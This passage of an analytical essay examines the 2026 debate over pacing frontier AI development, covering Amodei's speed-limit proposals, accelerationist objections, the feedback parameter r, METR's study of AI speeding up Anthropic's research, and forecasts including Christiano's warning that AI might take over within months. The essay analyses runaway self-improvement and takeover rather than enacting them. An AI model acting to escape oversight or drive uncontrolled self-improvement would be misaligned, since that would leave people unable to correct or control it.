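The other main objection was competition with China. "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," Sacks told CBS. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei's plan included a full pause only as the last of four levels of coordination with China, so China would pause too. The objection is stronger against a slowdown by American companies alone, but then it also applies to Sacks's own advice, because a voluntary slowdown would help China as much as a compulsory one of the same length. Sacks could reply that companies would speed up again if their lead shrank, whereas regulations tend to stay in place. That is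 plausible, but it is an argument about the permanence of regulation and only indirectly about China.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal. But Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back and preserve an American monopoly, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

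The New Indian Express points out that Amodei wants the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead over China, partly through controls on chip exports. In the Leuven model, when the leader pauses and the follower keeps racing, a greater fear of catastrophe stops the follower, not a shortage of chips. If the winner takes everything, even a small chance of winning can seem worth the attempt. By this reasoning, Trump's remark makes an agreement less likely because it signals to China that the prize is as large as it could be.

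Pacing would also be hard to verify. Amodei took the SALT treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union as a precedent for a "speed limit" on AI's self-improvement. Those treaties limited missiles, which satellites could count, but a data centre training an AI's successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference in American laboratories, but China would have to admit them too. Even inside a laboratory, it is unclear what they would measure. Nathan Lambert, in Schneider, Lambert and Sun's *ModelTalk*, argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

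### Do opponents picture a slow kind of "fast"?

Zvi's broader criticism is that opponents of pacing want AI to go "fast" but imagine something that is not very fast. If so, they may disagree with Amodei less about how fast AI should go than about how fast it will go if nobody limits it.

The charge fits Verdon fairly well, except for his remark about Anthropic's singleton. He wants acceleration, but he rejects an overnight explosion and expects a plateau while the power supply catches up. He imagined that an Earth without heavy regulation would "keep smoothly accelerating".

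It is harder to apply to Sacks. In August 2025 he said that events had contradicted predictions of a rapid takeoff, but he did not forecast a speed in his replies of September 2026. In May 2025 he had called superintelligence beyond human control a legitimate worry but insisted that there was no evidence for the level of alarm. His reliance on liability does assume that the first disasters will be small enough for courts and customers to respond to, which is more likely if AI improves slowly. However, he may not have thought of this assumption as a forecast.

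Zvi's charge does not fit Trump. Trump's view of AI as a winner-take-all race makes most sense if AI soon gives one side an overwhelming advantage. If AI were an ordinary technology that spread over decades, finishing a year behind would be unpleasant but not decisive. Taken literally, his view implies something close to a fast takeoff, and it is why he opposes slowing down. The charge is therefore worth putting to any opponent of pacing, but it describes only some of them.

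### How an accelerationist could support pacing

Venkatesh Rao published the essay *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* in September. An accelerationist can make such a case from premises that Verdon and Sacks already accept.

Some opponents of pacing expect a slow takeoff. Suppose governments agreed that some measure of AI's capability must not grow more than fourfold in a year. If Verdon is right about power shortages and the measure only doubles each year, companies will never reach the limit, and compliance checks will be almost the only burden. The limit would slow AI only if the explosive growth he considers impossible began. The more confident someone is that takeoff will be slow, the less they should expect such a limit to delay the benefits of AI. They can still distrust the officials, who might lower the limit later. That seems to me a real danger.

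Verdon also fears a large gap in capabilities. If a rival is six months behind and capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable. If capability doubles every three months, it is four times as capable, and if it doubles every month, 64 times. A limit on speed would keep this gap small even if the rival stayed six months behind.

Verdon has also become less hostile to central control. He said in Hsu's episode that he once wanted pure decentralization but now sees a need for some balance, with a few simple decisions made centrally. His example was the Federal Reserve, which sets one number and leaves the rest to companies. A speed limit on AI development would be a similar rule, if anyone could find the right thing to measure, but Verdon has not endorsed one. He thought that no current proposal had the right scope and that no regulation was best until people understood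 how AI works.

Sacks gave a more political reason when he said that pacing would create "breathing room for a more intelligent conversation about regulation" than Senator Bernie Sanders's "shut it all down". To use invented figures, suppose there is a 20% chance that a disaster will lead to a ten-year ban on new AI, which makes the expected delay two years. If pacing delays AI by one year but reduces the chance of a ban to 5%, the expected delay is a year and a half, and someone who cares only about getting AI soon should prefer pacing. If the chance of a ban without pacing were only 10%, the same person should prefer to race. Fist and Khan are more hopeful. They think that, with the right preparation, people might manage the risks of automated research while AI improves faster and spreads more widely than it does now.

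Someone who accepts this case can still believe that AGI is near and that takeoff will probably be slow. But they give up the conclusion that no deliberate brake is necessary, since the brake is there in case they are wrong about takeoff. Andreessen leaves no room for a brake in his manifesto, where he claims that any deceleration of AI will lead to deaths. Verdon's comparison with the Federal Reserve leaves a little room for one.

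## Measuring how far AI speeds up AI research, September to December 2026

How much would be lost by putting a speed limit on AI depends on how fast AI would improve without one. Verdon expected progress to level off for a while, whereas Amodei feared that AI would build its successors faster and faster. Both thought that better AI helps with AI research, but they disagreed about whether that help grows faster than the research gets harder. In the last months of 2026, people could use measurements to argue about this, although Anthropic kept most of the best ones private.

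### What *r* measures

People who model the feedback loop often sum up its strength in a number called *r*. This is the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which is all the work researchers have ever done on the problem. If AI does all the research and computing power is not a limit, progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

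Software capability can be measured by how much AI labour a company gets from the same chips. When it doubles, the company has twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last. With twice the workforce, that doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long as the last. The final column below assumes that the first doubling takes two months, an invented figure.

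| *r* | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 19% more | 49 months |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 11% less | 13 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as capable by this measure. In the top row, progress slows down throughout but still reaches that level in about four years. So *r* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but how fast it is also depends on how long the first doubling takes.

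Nobody can measure *r* directly yet, because people still do much of the research and chips are scarce. Everyone in the debate has to infer it from indirect evidence.

### Why growth need not be vertical

At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last by the same proportion, so infinitely many doublings would take about 18 months in total. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Nobody expects capability to become infinite, so the model must become inaccurate before then.

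In August, Forethought published *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which works out what a real loop would need in order to follow such a curve. The paper's main equation is d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, where *A* is capability. The exponent *r* is not quite the same as the number in the table, though the threshold for both is 1. The important finding is that growth can become vertical only if the generation time, which is the time the loop takes to get from one AI to its successor, shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every generation takes three months, there are only four in a year, and four finite improvements give a finite result however large they are.

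Real generations probably have a minimum length because they involve training runs and experiments. Suppose each trip around the loop doubles capability, the first takes two months, *r* is 1.2, and no trip can take less than one month. The loop reaches that minimum after six doublings, or about nine months. From then on capability doubles every month, or about 4,000-fold a year. Although this is no longer a singularity, a government would find it almost as hard to keep up with.

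The improvements could also grow while the generation time stays fixed. If an AI improved by one doubling in the first month, two in the second, four in the third and eight in the fourth, it would be about 33,000 times as capable after four months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a class of growth like this, which is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time, and argues that other modellers have neglected it. Showing that an infinite explosion is impossible therefore doesn't rule out this kind of growth.

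### The case that the loop is weak

Ramez Naam is a techno-optimist who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near. In September he estimated that the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research was five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. The economics writer Noah Smith published a guest post by Naam and summarized its arguments in the newsletter Noahpinion. Naam argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. He expects each gain in AI's ability to produce a smaller speedup than the last, and argues that faster progress would need exponentially more computing power and money. He also saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating.

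According to Noahpinion, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but show that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They estimate a model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

Their conclusion is sensible, but the rising difficulty of research does not by itself put *r* below 1. Ideas get harder to find in every row of the table. Even at *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before, but progress speeds up because the workforce doubles. The loop slows down only if the work required more than doubles each time. Naam's point about computing power seems stronger to me, because the calculation of *r* leaves out limits on chips. If better AI needs ever larger experiments, the loop can run only as fast as companies can get hardware.

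Naam's claim that there was no acceleration was the easiest to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had tested this in April by fitting several curves to past data and comparing how well each predicted results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. This is not evidence of a feedback loop, because a new technique can raise the speed of progress once without causing it to keep rising.

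### METR's study of Anthropic

A small METR team spent about eleven weeks at Anthropic, finishing in late October, looking for a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The team examined results from unreleased models, computing budgets, headcounts and internal surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Zvi notes that the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

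The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and the other evidence they saw, most of the staff on the project estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as before.

Anthropic's published estimates had been lower. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives that card's estimate as at least 1.5 times. The estimate in a card for the smaller Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 times, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi concedes that someone who saw only the public models could still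 argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old pace.

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used to train models. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. On the simplest reading, this means that if progress is twice as fast as before, it would be 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR thought causes other than AI had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. AI was still mostly assisting people rather than making discoveries alone, but there were signs that this would soon change.

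Employees gave much larger figures. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and a programmer who works 12 times as fast does not make the whole company 12 times as fast.

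The AECI result is also less solid than its confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. One explanation METR offers is that Anthropic's early scores understated its progress. For example, a rise from 10 points a year to 20 would double Anthropic's pace, but if the true earlier figure was 14, the increase would be only about 40%. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

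METR lists further reasons why it might be wrong in either direction. AECI focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gains in other work. But some of the growth rates had risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful models became in practice.

### What outsiders cannot check

METR warns that Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration are largely redacted, so the 80% figure is the hardest to assess.

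Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. If the redacted material explains how to speed up AI research, publishing it would make the problem worse. But then the public is likely to see less of the evidence for a fast loop as that evidence gets stronger.

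Anthropic's previous public statement erred toward understating its speedup, although a company about to sell shares might be suspected of wanting to look fast. In August it said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a private version of the same document, considered it plausible that it had exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. The public wording gave no hint that the figure might be so close to 2.

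The factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a sign of danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned of this in November. If the models had crossed the threshold, almost four months of the correction lag had passed before anyone outside had a reason to respond.

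### What a doubled pace implies

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers. The argument has several steps:

1. AI improves through better algorithms and through more computing power. If only algorithms speed up, they have to more than double their pace to double the total. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
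2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the chips for experiments stay the same, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace needs still more labour. That brings the figure to roughly 10 times.

The result is close to the 12 times that employees reported, but both figures are rough and could agree by chance. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. That would help more than hiring ten times as many people, because they would get in one another's way.

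Naam could use the same calculation. If it takes ten times as much labour to double the pace, the returns to labour are poor, and even an enormous workforce of AI researchers would soon run short of chips. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. By Cotra's rule, if a whole workforce sped up that much with the same chips, algorithms would improve about seven times as fast, which is far less than 50 but still faster than anything METR found.

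Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, argues that such researchers will arrive soon because AI research resembles mathematics. Researchers can check the answers, so AI can practise thousands of times. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics in 88 hours. The comparison works well for small experiments but is weaker for ideas that people can judge only after a large training run, because even a very clever model cannot practise on thousands of those runs.

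METR's finding shows that AI has made research faster, but it does not settle whether *r* is above 1, because AI might help about as much next year as it does now. Suppose instead that the pace doubles with every two years' worth of progress at the old rate. At today's doubled pace, the next two years' worth would take 12 months, the following two 6 months, and the two after that 3 months. Anthropic would make six years of progress in 21 months, compared with three and a half if the pace stayed at twice the old rate. We cannot tell which is closer to the truth from one year of mostly private data, but Cotra warns that simply extrapolating the accelerating pattern implies superintelligence within a year.

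METR found no major shortage of algorithmic ideas, data or computing power that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, since its view of the likely obstacles changed several times as it learned more.

### The forecasts of November

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, had been expecting a later takeoff than its scenario described. After METR's report, Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher, able to take over AI research completely, moved from about 2030 to 2027. All of the group's forecasters thought 2027 likely if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They wrote that if METR was right, AI was already speeding up progress five months ahead of the scenario.

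Daniel Kokotajlo had given acceleration on this scale only about a 4% chance, according to Zvi. A hypothetical example shows why one surprise can change a forecast so much. A forecaster gives 10% to a fast model of AI progress, in which this result had a 30% chance, and 90% to a slow one, in which it had a 1% chance. Overall, she gave the result about a 4% chance. After seeing it, she should raise the fast model to about 77%. But if there is a 50% chance that the result is an artifact of how Anthropic measures progress, she should raise it to only about 44%. Much of the change in the forecasts therefore depends on how much the forecasters trust evidence they could not see.

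Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people had begun to expect superintelligence that year. He also thought the report should have surprised people less, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things for months.

These forecasts describe a steep ramp, in which AI progress is already speeding up and each new model speeds it up further. None of them requires a discontinuity. Sacks argued in 2025 that the rapid takeoff was not happening. By November 2026, the people he disagreed with had better evidence that one might be starting, but not proof.

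Paul Christiano's response is the most striking because he had defined slow takeoff and expected one. Zvi reports that in talks after METR's report and an interview with Patel, Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, said AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

Such a takeover would not fit Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. After three years of about 3% growth, world output would have to grow by more than 80% in the fourth to double in the four years to late 2027. If AI took control on that schedule, either the economy would have skipped the four-year doubling, or output would have stayed on its trend until the end, as Yudkowsky expected. Christiano had always given a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, so he was not necessarily abandoning his earlier reasoning. But he made the best-known case for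 gradual takeoff, and he is now asking for a temporary stop.

### Amodei's second essay

On November 30, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He still thought companies should slow down, and he set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier more generally.

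Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. A qualified government agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exception for safety research. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and held back general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

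The proposal sets a minimum for the generation time in Forethought's paper. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 cycles a year, even if training takes no time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days allows four to six. If each cycle doubled capability, it could grow at most about 67 million-fold in a year with the 14-day wait, and 16-fold to 64-fold with the longer waits. Capability could still grow quickly if each cycle brought a large gain, but the growth curve could not become vertical.

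*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures model to estimate how much time the measures would gain. The estimates are medians from very wide ranges.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

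The gain before full automation is small because researchers would still have powerful AI, though it would be two or three months older. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. In the model, the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time people need to reduce the risks. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower progress. He thinks it would also require an international agreement, because America's lead over China doesn't allow that much time. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious.

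The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had already compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and he now thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He supposes that a runaway loop might need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, shorter than most of the correction lags discussed so far.

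### What the opponents replied

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called the essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He thought the regulator would be the idea's single point of failure, since Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials with power to shut it down. He also expected established companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and keep others out.

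Le Pogam overstates the omission. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process so that officials cannot block models through arbitrary or secret decisions. Le Pogam could reply that the quality of the process would still depend on the people who run it, and even Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of measuring AI risk is so poor. But Le Pogam, like Sacks and Verdon, opposed the brake because of who would control it, and that objection would be equally strong if takeoff took a month or twenty years.

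An accelerationist can also reasonably object that a company which slows down alone mostly gives up its place to competitors. Google had released four new Gemini models since mid-October. Amodei himself says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, which is why he considers six weeks a large sacrifice. But in September Google employee Logan Kilpatrick said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", which makes it harder to claim that the feedback loop is only Anthropic's sales pitch.

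Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises that suspicion. Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days before the essay. It had told investors about the training delay in October, and nobody outside the company can confirm the original date or the new one. The company also decides which work counts as safety research under the 14-day rule. These are fair criticisms of a voluntary promise, but they are stronger reasons to have Amodei's embedded evaluators than to reject them.

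### Smith's argument that steady progress is enough

Noah Smith thinks the debate about an intelligence explosion may matter less than people suppose. In Noahpinion, he argues that if an explosion is possible, it will happen, because people might slow AI progress but will never stop it completely. Halving the speed of progress might delay the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Smith doubts that alignment researchers could use the extra time to make an explosion safe.

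Two to five years would still matter. Illinois took about 18 months from signing its law to requiring audits, so five years would allow three such rounds. Smith also treats pacing as happening before the explosion and only postponing it. A waiting period would also slow each cycle of the loop during the explosion, provided that companies still obeyed it.

Smith's second argument is more relevant to accelerationism. He observes that in about three years AI went from failing at addition to solving problems beyond the best mathematicians, and that nobody calls this an explosion. If progress continues at its present steady rate, he expects AI to surpass people in most domains within a fairly small number of years. It would then look like a god to us whether or not it had improved itself explosively.

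The economic effects could still be sudden. Smith points to research on electricity and computerized machines suggesting that a technology does little for an industry until it becomes worth adopting, then raises productivity very quickly. He calls these jumps "little local Singularities". Suppose a person does a job for $100, and AI's price for the same job starts at $800 and halves every year. Customers have no reason to switch until the prices match after three years, and a year later AI costs half as much. Although the price fell steadily, most of the workers would lose their jobs at about the same time.

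The history of electricity gives the gradualist some support. Electricity transformed one industry after another, and people adapted partly because the changes came at different times and each industry could learn from the last. People may adapt to AI in the same way if hospitals, courts and factories find it worth adopting in different years. But a single new model can improve at law, accounting and programming at once, so many industries could find AI worth adopting at the same time.

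Smith's argument weakens the reassurance as a whole more than it supports it. Naam, Garicano and Imas may be right that the loop is too weak for an explosion, which would support the premise that takeoff will be slow. But it would not show that people can correct problems in time, because on Smith's account steady progress also leads to superhuman AI within years. An accelerationist who welcomes that outcome cannot call steady progress slow enough to be safe merely because it involves no explosion.

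Smith doubts that pacing, or slowing down so that alignment research can catch up, would work in an explosion, but he allows that it might work if AI progress is steady, as gradualists expect. Someone who accepts his argument and doubts that an explosion is coming therefore has more reason to support pacing than someone who thinks one is inevitable.
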